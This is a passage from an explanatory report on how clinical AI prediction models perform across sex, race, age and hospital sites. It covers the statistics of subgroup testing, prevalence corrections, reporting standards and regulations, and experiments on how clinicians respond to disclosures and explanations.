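Researchers also disagree about what counts as bias. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes four models that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of bowel cancer surgery, based on 112,077 patients. The AUC and both kinds of error rate differed significantly between racial groups. The models nevertheless passed the chosen fairness test for Black and White patients, and failed it only for a mixed "Other" category. The test, the four-fifths rule from US employment law, compares how often two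 groups receive a favourable prediction. It doesn't check whether the predictions are right, so a model could pass while guessing at random for one group.

Most studies compare only groups that the researchers chose in advance, usually by sex, age or race. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) instead uses a method that repeatedly splits the patients wherever a model's performance differs most. The paper applies this method to six models that predict death after a heart attack. Their performance varied with age and sex, but also with blood pressure and Killip class, a grade of heart failure. A report that gave results only for men and women would not show a weakness in, say, older patients with low blood pressure.

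### Worse ranking on darker skin

Models that classify skin images are the best-known example of models that separate harmful from harmless conditions less well in one group. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues drew attention to their weaker performance on dark skin in 2022, and newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined 18 studies published since 2020, only six of which gave results by skin tone. In those six, the AUC was 0.89 for lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I–III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV–VI). This means that when the models compared a harmful lesion with a harmless one, they ranked the harmless one as more likely to be harmful 18 times in 100 on darker skin and 11 times in 100 on lighter skin.

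The difference between skin tones may arise because large collections of skin images contain mostly lighter skin, but the review could not test this because it compared finished models and did not vary their training data. Performance varied about as much by setting as by skin tone, with an AUC of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 with smartphone photographs. A person with dark skin who uses a phone app may face both disadvantages.

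Tjiu and Lu also found that the AUC rose from about 0.83 in studies from 2020–2021 to 0.89 in those from 2024–2025. Performance can improve for patients as a whole even if the gap between skin tones stays the same.

### Predicted risks that are wrong for one group

A model can rank a group's patients by risk fairly well and still estimate their risks incorrectly. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested a model for identifying heart disease from electrocardiograms on patients from a hospital that had not supplied its training data. The AUC was 0.801 for women and 0.778 for men, and it differed little between racial groups. The model performed worse in older patients, as the table shows.

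| Age | Share with the disease | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 31.7% | 0.773 | 0.91 |
| 65–79 | 50.9% | 0.751 | 0.84 |
| 80 and over | 69.5% | 0.732 | 0.79 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. If the model is right about patients whose predicted risk is 50%, a slope of 0.79 means that about 85% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the disease, as do about 15% of those with a predicted risk of 10%.

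The AUC was lower in every age group than for either sex, partly because disease is much more common in old age. A model can easily rank a sick 85-year-old above a healthy 40-year-old, and such pairs count towards the AUC for all women or all men but not towards the AUC for a single age group. A lower AUC within an age group therefore doesn't always mean that the model serves that group badly. However, this effect doesn't explain the falling calibration slope.

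*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* studies a model that predicts death within 30 days of intensive care. The model's AUC was 0.897 overall and between 0.878 and 0.914 in every racial group. But among the 895 Black patients, predicted and actual risk differed by 2.4 percentage points, and the researchers recommended correcting the model before use because of this gap. If about a tenth of those patients died, chance alone would typically shift the observed death rate by about one point, so the gap may be real but its size is uncertain.

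Some models pass this check. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a model that predicted the observed number of events in each of four groups: Black patients, White patients, women and men. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in such totals. The typical error was 1.5 percentage points for Black patients and 0.8 to 1.2 points for the other three groups.

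### More missed cases at a shared threshold

When the same risk threshold is used for everyone, a model misses more cases in a group with lower predicted risks, even if it is better at ranking patients within that group. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a model built on Jordanian health records.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
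| AUC | 0.854 | 0.757 |
| Cases missed at the shared threshold | 24% | 10% |
| Patients without the outcome wrongly flagged | 20% | 51% |

The share of cases the model missed was more than twice as large in women as in men, and men received far more false alarms. The model's calibration was acceptable for both sexes, so the likely reason is that men had higher risks, which put more of them above the threshold.

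In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models were more likely to label sick patients as healthy, an error researchers call underdiagnosis, if those patients came from under-served groups. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* defines the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model labels "No Finding". The underdiagnosis gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates.

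Chance can inflate this gap because it is the difference between the two most extreme groups. Suppose a model's true underdiagnosis rate is 20% for each of eight groups, such as Asian women and Black men. If researchers test it on 100 sick patients from each group, the gap will still average about 11 percentage points. Small groups can therefore make a model look unfair, so researchers need to compare the gap with the one they would expect by chance.

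*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of 27 imaging studies, found lower sensitivity or more underdiagnosis for minority patients in some settings, but the results depended on the model, the type of image and the population.

These comparisons have begun to include large pretrained models. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* tested three general-purpose models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their AUCs for detecting an enlarged heart were 1.3 to 3.0 points higher in men than in women, while their sensitivity was similar. The largest difference was in false alarms, with Gemini correctly clearing 49.3% of the men without an enlarged heart but only 40.5% of the women. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 1.5 to 16.2 points, so the true difference could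 be small. Models pretrained on medical images may behave differently.

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* reports much larger gaps in four models that predict whether patients will stop taking medication for opioid addiction too early. Among patients who stayed in treatment, the models wrongly flagged Black patients 25 to 30 percentage points more often than White patients. Among those who stopped, the models correctly flagged Black patients 22 to 25 points more often. The gap between men and women was under three points.

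Which group this harms depends on how a clinic uses the prediction. If the clinic offers extra support to flagged patients, White patients who are about to stop are more likely to go without it. If the clinic becomes reluctant to treat flagged patients, the false alarms mainly harm Black patients.

### Models that fail for everyone in a new place

Comparing groups will not show that a model has become equally bad for all of them. In an extreme case from psychiatry, Adam Chekroud and colleagues tested models that predict how patients with schizophrenia will respond to treatment. They reported in 2024 that the models worked within the trial that had supplied their training data, but did no better than chance in other trials.

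*External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* describes a milder example. The tool is a model that estimates how well nursing home residents can manage daily activities. In a new group of residents, its AUC for abilities three months ahead was 0.596 for women and 0.589 for men. These figures are almost equal, but neither is much better than guessing. After the researchers adapted the model, its AUC rose to 0.744 for women and 0.737 for men.

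Kidney injury models also perform very differently at different hospitals. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, built a model at one US health system and tested it at five others. For injuries of stage 2 or worse, the AUC was 0.81 among later patients at the original system and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere. At one site, refitting the model on local data raised the AUC for any injury from 0.71 to 0.83. Women made up between 44% and 53% of admissions at all six systems, so the mix of men and women can explain little of the variation. Song and colleagues attribute it to different risk factors mattering at different sites.

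*Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* describes five models trained at a Korean hospital and tested on US intensive care patients. Their success depended on the type of model and how far ahead it had to predict. The table gives the AUC for predictions at the onset of the injury and 72 hours earlier.

| Model | Korea, at onset | US, at onset | Korea, 72 hours ahead | US, 72 hours ahead |
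|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.599 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.648 |
| Transformer | 0.924 | 0.962 | 0.901 | 0.713 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.899 | 0.686 | 0.867 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.630 | 0.821 | 0.620 |

When predicting at the onset of kidney injury, the three neural networks did no worse in the US than in Korea, while the two simpler models did much worse. When predicting three days before onset, all five models did poorly in the US. The neural networks had scored above 0.90 on that task in Korea, so they may have relied on patterns specific to the Korean hospital. The US result at onset is based on only 273 patients with kidney injury, and a prediction at onset gives doctors no early warning.

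Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that treated patient groups equally at one hospital did not always do so at another.

### Models that held up

Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026), in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, trained a model on 51,833 intensive care stays. Among later patients, its AUC was 0.84 for women and 0.83 for men. At seven hospitals in the northeastern US, it was 0.82 for both. At a shared threshold, the model's sensitivity was 75.5% for women and 74.2% for men, and its results were similar across racial groups. The clearest exception was patients with sepsis, for whom the AUC was 0.79 in both tests.

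The data behind that model was about 46% female, so its success isn't evidence that a model can overcome a shortage of women in its data. Although the model performed equally for both sexes, it was not an effective early warning, because it raised an alert more than six hours ahead for fewer than a third of kidney injuries.

*Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* contains better evidence about skewed training data. It describes a model by Noseworthy and colleagues that detects when the heart's main chamber pumps weakly. The developers used only data from non-Hispanic White patients, but the model performed consistently across racial and ethnic groups in a separate test. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, models that predict childhood obesity even did slightly better for African American children, and for children on Medicaid,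 the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, than for all children together.

Scanlon, O'Hara and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a cancer population derived AKI machine learning algorithm*, tested a model that predicts kidney injury up to 30 days ahead. It was trained on data from 48,865 patients at a cancer hospital in Manchester. The AUC was 0.881 at that hospital and 0.821 in a US database of critical care patients. Among the US patients, the AUC was higher for those without a cancer diagnosis (0.836) than for those with one (0.801), so the model was not limited to the kind of patient it was trained on.

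However, the model needs a blood test called total protein, which most of the US patients never had, so the researchers could include only 28,498 of the 273,356 patients with at least one of the necessary blood results. Doctors presumably had reasons to order the test, so the patients included may differ from the rest. The model's performance also depends on how researchers define kidney injury. Its AUC was 0.821 with the British definition used in training, but 0.752 with the international one.

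Lyu, Fan and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of a skewed training set, in response to the veterans' model. In *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, they used records of intensive care patients in Switzerland to train models on one sex only and test them on the other. One model was a rebuilt version of DeepMind's neural network, and the other used boosted decision trees. After a correction for how common kidney injury was in each sex, both models transferred well from men to women and from women to men, but both did worse for patients aged 16 to 30.

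### Why precision needs a prevalence correction

The correction was necessary because Lyu and colleagues scored their models partly by precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the outcome. If p is the prevalence,

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)).

Suppose a model detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, in both women and men. If 20% of men have the outcome, then among 1,000 men there are 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, a precision of 67%. If 10% of women have it, then among 1,000 women there are 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, a precision of 47%. The model tells sick patients from healthy ones equally well in both sexes, but its precision is 20 points lower for women because fewer of them have the outcome.

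The same problem affects the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. On this measure, a model that guesses at random gets a score about equal to the prevalence, so it would get about 0.2 for men and 0.1 for women. The ordinary AUC does not have this problem, because it compares patients who have the outcome with patients who do not, however many there are of each.

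To correct for prevalence, researchers scale a group's false alarms to the number they would expect if the outcome were as common as in a reference population. With one prediction per patient, the scaling factor is

[p_group / (1 − p_group)] × [(1 − p_reference) / p_reference].

With the men's prevalence of 20% as the reference, the factor for women is (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 0.44. Multiplying the women's 90 false alarms by this factor gives 40, so their precision becomes 80 / 120 = 67%, the same as the men's. Lyu and colleagues instead used the prevalence in their whole population as the reference.

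The corrected figure shows whether the model discriminates equally well in both groups. Doctors who have to respond to alarms on the ward need the uncorrected figure, because 53% of the alarms about women would still be false. The correction also assumes that sensitivity and the false alarm rate would stay the same if the outcome became more common, which may not be true if the extra cases were milder and harder to detect.

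### What separates the failures from the successes

These models differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest why some fail. A group's share of the training data does not, by itself, reliably predict how well a model will work for that group. The heart model trained only on White patients still performed well for other groups, and the electrocardiogram model's performance was affected more by old age than by sex or race.

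How much the group changes the model's input data may matter more. Skin colour alters the whole image in which a classifier has to find a lesion. The Swiss models used measurements such as urine output and creatinine, which may change in much the same way in women and men before a kidney injury. This would fit the finding by Alloula and colleagues that a group's share of the training data matters more when a model represents that group separately from others. Nobody has tested this idea across the models described here.

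A model may also perform worse for a group whose records are less complete. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes asthma models whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others. The researchers attributed part of the gap to the missing records. Adding more poor children to the training set might not have closed the gap if their records were equally incomplete.

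Some apparent successes depend on the choice of measure. The pancreatic cancer model described earlier had a slightly higher AUC in women than in men, although its training records contained more men. But *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* also compared the number of cancer cases among the patients at highest predicted risk with the number expected, and by that measure the model did better for men. A hospital that planned to screen only the highest-risk patients would care more about the second result.

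Most of the kidney models that held up were tested on an easier task than predicting severe injuries alone. Hourani, Scanlon and Lyu and their colleagues all counted mild injuries too. For injuries of any stage, the reconstructed veterans' model also ranked women and men about equally well at Michigan. Its clearest weakness there was in severe injuries among women, so Lyu and colleagues' results are compatible with those from Michigan. Repeating the Swiss experiment with only severe injuries would show whether a model trained only on men can predict those injuries in women.

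## What tests and disclosures would let users judge such a model correctly?

If a model's training data came mostly from men, a doctor who wants to know how reliable it is for women needs a score from a test that included enough women. The doctor also has to see and understand that score. Statisticians can calculate fairly exactly how many women are enough, but researchers have much less evidence about which disclosures people understand and use.

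### How many women a test needs

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 patients, 94% of them men, and it is right for 48 of the 60 women, or 80%. Another 60 women would probably have given a different figure. The usual approximate 95% margin for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of people. For these women the margin is 10 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. A margin of 5 points requires 246 women and a margin of 2.5 points requires 984, because halving the margin takes four times as many people. If only 6% of test patients are women, a developer needs 4,100 patients to get 246 women. It is usually cheaper to recruit extra women for the test and report the results for each sex separately.

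The formula is unreliable when measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model is right for all 20 women in a test, the formula gives a zero margin of error, yet a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

Small groups also make it easy to miss a real difference. If the model was right for 90% of the 940 men, the gap between the sexes is 10 points, with a margin of error of just over 10 points. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant difference between men and women, although the data is compatible with a gap of 20 points. The confidence interval would show that possibility, so it is more useful to readers than a statement about significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 85%, the developer would need about 680 people of each sex.

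Testing a model on a rare outcome takes many more patients, because sensitivity is measured only in people who have the outcome. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs 246 women with the outcome. If 5% of women develop it, the developer must test 4,920 women, and a dataset that is 94% male would need 82,000 patients to include that many women.

The AUC also depends mainly on the number of people with the outcome, often called events. Each sick woman forms a pair with every healthy woman in the test, which produces a huge number of pairs, but all the pairs that include the same sick woman depend on her one predicted risk. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the resulting uncertainty in 1982. When healthy patients far outnumber sick ones, it simplifies to

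margin ≈ 1.96 × A × √((1 − A) / ((1 + A) × e)),

where A is the AUC and e is the number of events. The number of healthy patients no longer appears. The table uses the full formula for an AUC of 0.80.

| Women tested | Women with the outcome | Margin for the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | ±0.12 |
| 10,000 | 20 | ±0.12 |
| 1,000 | 200 | ±0.04 |

A margin of error of 0.05 requires about 110 women with the outcome, and adding 9,000 healthy women makes almost no difference to that margin. The test set for the veterans' kidney model included only about 20 women with severe kidney injuries.

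Testing calibration also requires enough events. If a model predicts 20 infections in a group of women and 20 occur, it looks perfectly calibrated, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 150% of the predicted rate. With 100 infections, the range narrows to roughly 83% to 121%.

### New hospitals, local patients and later years

External validation can reveal that a model depends on the practices of the hospital where it was built, but it can still miss poor performance in women. If developers test a model from one veterans' hospital at another, nearly all the patients will again be men. If they test it at a general hospital but publish only the overall AUC, readers can't tell how well it works for women. A good result at one hospital also may not hold at the next, as Song and colleagues found with their kidney injury model.

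A hospital can get more relevant evidence by testing the model on its own patients before anyone acts on the predictions. For example, it can run the model for some months without showing staff the predicted risks, then compare those risks with what happened to the patients. This tests the model with the hospital's own laboratory, staff and mix of patients.

The main difficulty is collecting enough cases. If a hospital admits 5,000 patients a year, half of them women, and the outcome affects 2% of patients, it would see 50 women a year with that outcome. It would need more than two years to collect the 110 events required for a reasonably precise AUC. Several similar hospitals could pool their results, though a problem at one of them might not show up in the pooled figure.

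Local records may lack the same diagnoses as the training data, in which case only an independent re-examination of some patients would reveal the problem. A silent test also does not show how staff will respond to the predictions, including whether they will follow the model as often for women as for men.

Hospitals can keep measuring a model's performance by group after they start using it, since patients, treatments and laboratory methods change. But with 50 affected women a year, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of 11 points, so a real fall to 70% could go unnoticed for a year or more. Checking more often does not solve this, because a hospital that checks ten groups every month makes 120 comparisons a year, and about six will cross the usual 5% threshold by chance.

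Once doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the data used to monitor it. Suppose a model flags 100 women, 50 of whom would develop a kidney injury without treatment, and doctors prevent 20 of those injuries. The records will show 30 injuries among the flagged women, so the share of correct alarms will seem to have fallen from 50% to 30%, even though the model is no worse. Monitoring can also overstate a model's performance. If doctors order fewer tests for women the model does not flag, they will miss some disease among them, and the model will appear more sensitive than it is. A hospital can limit this problem by testing a random sample of unflagged patients.

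### What the reporting standards cover

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a model card, a one- or two-page description of a model's intended uses, data and performance. Their template includes separate results for groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women. It also includes details of the training data, though Mitchell and her colleagues accept that companies may not always be able to provide them.

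Mark Sendak and colleagues adapted the idea for doctors in 2020. Their Model Facts label resembles the box of facts on a medicine packet, with directions for use and warnings about when not to use the model. It also includes the source and dates of the training data. Its performance table lists results by test, such as those at the local hospital or elsewhere, but has no set place for results by sex or race.

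Under the TRIPOD+AI checklist for research papers, authors should describe where their data came from, who was eligible and what the participants were like, and show how the test patients differed from the training patients. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including for important groups. A paper that followed the checklist fully would give readers nearly everything they need to judge a mostly male model. But the checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can follow it even if the model was tested on too few women, say 12, to show how well it works for them.

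PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps people reviewing such papers judge how far they can believe the results and whether the study's patients resemble those they have in mind. It has one set of questions about how researchers developed a model and another about how they tested it. Both sets cover the participants, inputs, outcome and analysis. It is most useful to people like guideline writers, who have time to work through dozens of questions.

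The STANDING Together recommendations, from a large international group, include 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them. Creators should record which groups are in the data, which are missing and why. Users should identify the groups who might be at a disadvantage and compare the model's performance across them. These recommendations address unrepresentative training data most directly, because creators should explain why people are missing as well as count them. The reason affects whether collecting more data would help. More years of data will add women if they are scarce because the hospital treats veterans. But if doctors seldom test women for the disease, more years will add few, and the women tested will still be an unusual selection.

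### What the law requires in late 2026

High-risk AI systems under the European Union's AI Act include many medical devices. Article 10 requires their training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and developers must look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. The article sets no minimum share for any group. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to include, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups and relevant information about its training data.

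Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. As of late 2026, European hospitals therefore cannot count on receiving this information.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices show that their data represents the intended patients, report performance by characteristics such as sex, age and race, and describe the device in a model card. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

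The US rules for decision support are becoming weaker. Hospitals' electronic record systems often include predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, that patients and most doctors never hear about as separate products. ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies these systems, introduced a rule on what their developers must disclose about such tools. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 developers have had to give users 31 facts about each tool, known as source attributes, including its intended population, training data, validation method, performance and known limits.

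On October 26, 2026, the office finalised a new rule, HTI-5, which removes this requirement (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, and the rest on January 1, 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The office had proposed abolishing 34 of its 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). It abolished only 14 in the end, but still removed the disclosures about AI.

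Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. Trials have not shown that such disclosures improve care, but the requirement had been in force for less than a year when the office proposed to end it, which left little time for a trial. Clinical utility is also a narrow test. A hospital committee deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert might read all 31 disclosed facts, even if a doctor with ten minutes for each patient never opens the list. Hospitals can still ask for this information before they buy a product, but from 2027 they will depend more on what the seller is willing to provide.

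### What clinicians ask for

In 2024, a Dutch team interviewed eight clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce AI in health care. The team showed every participant the same model described in three formats: a model card, a Model Facts label and a TRIPOD+AI report (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

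The clinicians wanted to know whose data the model had been trained on, so they could compare those people with their own patient. Their questions became more specific when they saw a section of the TRIPOD+AI example on the balance between types of patient. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on cancer patients at stage N1 (with limited spread to the lymph nodes) would also suit a patient at stage N2. The clinicians also wanted to know whom the developers had excluded, such as pregnant women.

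The first page of the Model Facts label was the most popular format, and the model card was the least popular. But the label left out the balance of patients, the reasons for exclusion and the size of the training set, all of which the TRIPOD+AI example included. Participants suggested putting a short summary in the software doctors already use, with more detail for those who want it.

These results show what clinicians say they want, which may differ from what would help them. Several participants wanted to know the size of the training set because they took it as a sign of the model's quality, and one clinician wanted the number of patients "for reliability". But a larger set is not necessarily more representative. Comparing a patient with the training population can also mislead. The heart model trained only on non-Hispanic White patients worked for other groups, so a doctor who rejected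 it for every Black patient would have gone without a useful tool.

Clinicians also found the AUC hard to apply. One pointed out that, for a given question, a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition who correctly test negative). The clinicians preferred figures tied to a decision, such as the number of missed cases.

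The study was small, and all the clinicians worked at academic or specialist hospitals and had used AI before. They all saw the formats in the same order, and none of them had to make a decision with the model. The researchers also deliberately varied the layout, with bullet points in one format and a table in another, so participants may have been reacting to the layout as much as to the content.

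A larger interview study suggests that many people don't think of training data. Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 80 people about AI that infers a person's mental state from sources such as phones and wearable sensors. Thirteen mentioned transparent, representative or extensive training as a reason to trust it, and 19 mentioned accuracy and validation. None of the 20 adolescents, who were the potential patients, mentioned training. A dominant consideration was whether the AI's output fitted what people already believed, which is consistent with Lu and Yin's experiments.

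### Explanations did not protect clinicians

Some disclosures concern a single prediction instead of the whole model. For example, an image model can highlight the parts of an X-ray that most affected its output. In principle, a doctor could then see when the model had used something irrelevant and ignore that prediction.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. Each clinician judged two cases alone and then up to six with an AI's predictions. The predictions for three of the six cases came from a standard model, and those for the other three came from a model with a deliberate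 systematic bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy without explanations | Diagnostic accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, so the biased models lowered their accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Explanations reduced the harm by about two points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped modestly, but not enough to undo the damage. The explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite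 explanations*.

Another experiment found that explanations added little to accuracy even when the model was good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

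Jabbour and colleagues' experiment most closely resembles the situation of a doctor using a model that fails for one group, because the model's bias affected identifiable kinds of patient. But nobody told the clinicians that the model was often wrong about people over 80, and they had to infer this from highlighted images. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on this type of explanation, but it does not show whether telling clinicians plainly how the model performed for each subgroup would have worked.

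### Short lessons for users

Another approach is to teach people how models fail, which seems necessary because people don't reliably notice when a model is working on unfamiliar cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an earlier experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, in which people relied on a model more for cases unlike its training data, even though it performed worse on them.

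Chiang and Yin then tested short tutorials for members of the public in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). They varied whether people got a tutorial, whether it was interactive, and whether it covered machine learning in general or the particular model. Participants then made decisions with the model's help, on cases both like and unlike its training data. Interactive tutorials about the particular model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task. The tutorials did not change how much people who were bad at the task relied on the model.

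A warning that a model may be wrong is useful only to someone who has a better answer. Patients can rarely diagnose themselves, so such a warning will rarely help them. Clinicians are in a better position, but those in the JAMA experiment followed the biased models even though they had the skill to do better.

Other attempts to teach people about a model's weaknesses have had mixed results. *To Err Is AI!* tested with 234 participants whether debugging an AI system helps people learn when to rely on it. The exercise lowered their reliance on the AI but did not make that reliance more appropriate, perhaps because they saw its weaknesses so early. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task, but it also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short lesson did not reduce students' over-reliance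 on incorrect answers from ChatGPT. Chatbots make different kinds of mistakes from clinical prediction models, so both results are weak evidence about patients or doctors.

### Three ways to present the same model

Take the model that is right for 90% of men and 70% of women, and whose training patients were 94% men. Its developer could present it in any of these ways:

- "94% of the patients in the training data were men."
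- "In tests on 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the model was right for 90% of men and 70% of women."
- "Do not use this model for women."

The description of the training data requires the most interpretation. Readers can infer from it that the model may be worse for women but not by how much, and for some models that inference would be wrong. In the experiment where people chose an AI to diagnose a rash, a description of skewed data had no detectable effect compared with no information. Experts can make better use of such a description, like the clinician who wanted the liver surgery score tested on more women. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, also cites research in which information about training data helped people understand a model. That is a weaker result than better decisions, however, and the videos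 that Suresh and colleagues showed did not help people reject wrong advice.

Users can answer their question directly from subgroup scores, which may also overcome a limitation of overall scores. Slides from the Origen Workshop (2025) summarise experiments in which a stated accuracy changed how much people relied on an AI overall, but did not help them tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. This is to be expected, since an overall figure is the same for every patient. Telling people how certain the AI was in each case did help. A subgroup score is a crude version of this information, because it gives a doctor a reason to be more careful with a woman than with a man.

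The evidence that people use subgroup scores well is mostly indirect. When Gaba and colleagues showed people an investment model's returns for men and women, many chose a lower average return to avoid a large gap between the two groups. The 2024 survey of experiments also reports that showing false positive rates helped people judge whether a model was fair. But participants in Suresh and colleagues' experiment did not adjust their trust to a model's stated accuracy on each set of photographs. Presentation may matter. For example, a doctor treating a woman could see only "right for 70 of 100 women in testing" beside the prediction, instead of having to find the figure in a table.

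A statement of whom the model is not meant for requires the least work from users, and such misuse does happen. Mingels and colleagues describe a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after treatment. A later study presented it as a guide to choosing the first treatment. Warnings can also change people's choices a great deal, and even a false warning did so in the investment experiments.

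That influence is a risk if the warning is wrong or too broad. Suppose doctors working without the model are right about 75% of women. Following a model that is right about 70% would probably make their decisions worse, so "do not use for women" is good advice. At a clinic where doctors are right about only 60% of women, the same advice would deprive women of a tool more accurate than their doctors. The developer usually does not know which kind of clinic will read the label. In the Dutch interviews, AI experts said that developers without clinical training find it hard to write these warnings, and they suggested blocking predictions outside the model's scope. Clinicians were divided. Some wanted to decide for themselves, because a fit 72-year-old may be healthier than someone in their sixties, while others expected doctors to ignore pop-up warnings.

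On this evidence, subgroup scores with confidence intervals are the best choice where enough people from the group have been tested. Where there has been no adequate test, a restriction on use makes more sense. The lack of testing should be stated as the reason, so that users don't assume, for example, that a model tested on too few women fails for women. Information about the training data is most useful to the people who decide which groups to test. A patient or doctor with little time needs it less, though a simple label can work, as it did in the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues.

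The experiments tested these kinds of information separately or in bundles, with different models and people, so this ranking could change. A direct trial would give clinicians the same model and patients, half of them women, and randomly assign each clinician to one of the three presentations or to the overall score alone. It would need to measure reliance separately for male and female patients. A good disclosure should make clinicians override the model more often when it is wrong about a woman, and leave them as willing as before to follow it when it is right about a man. If reliance fell equally for both sexes, as it might after an exercise like the one in *To Err Is AI!*, the disclosure would only have made clinicians more suspicious of the model in general.
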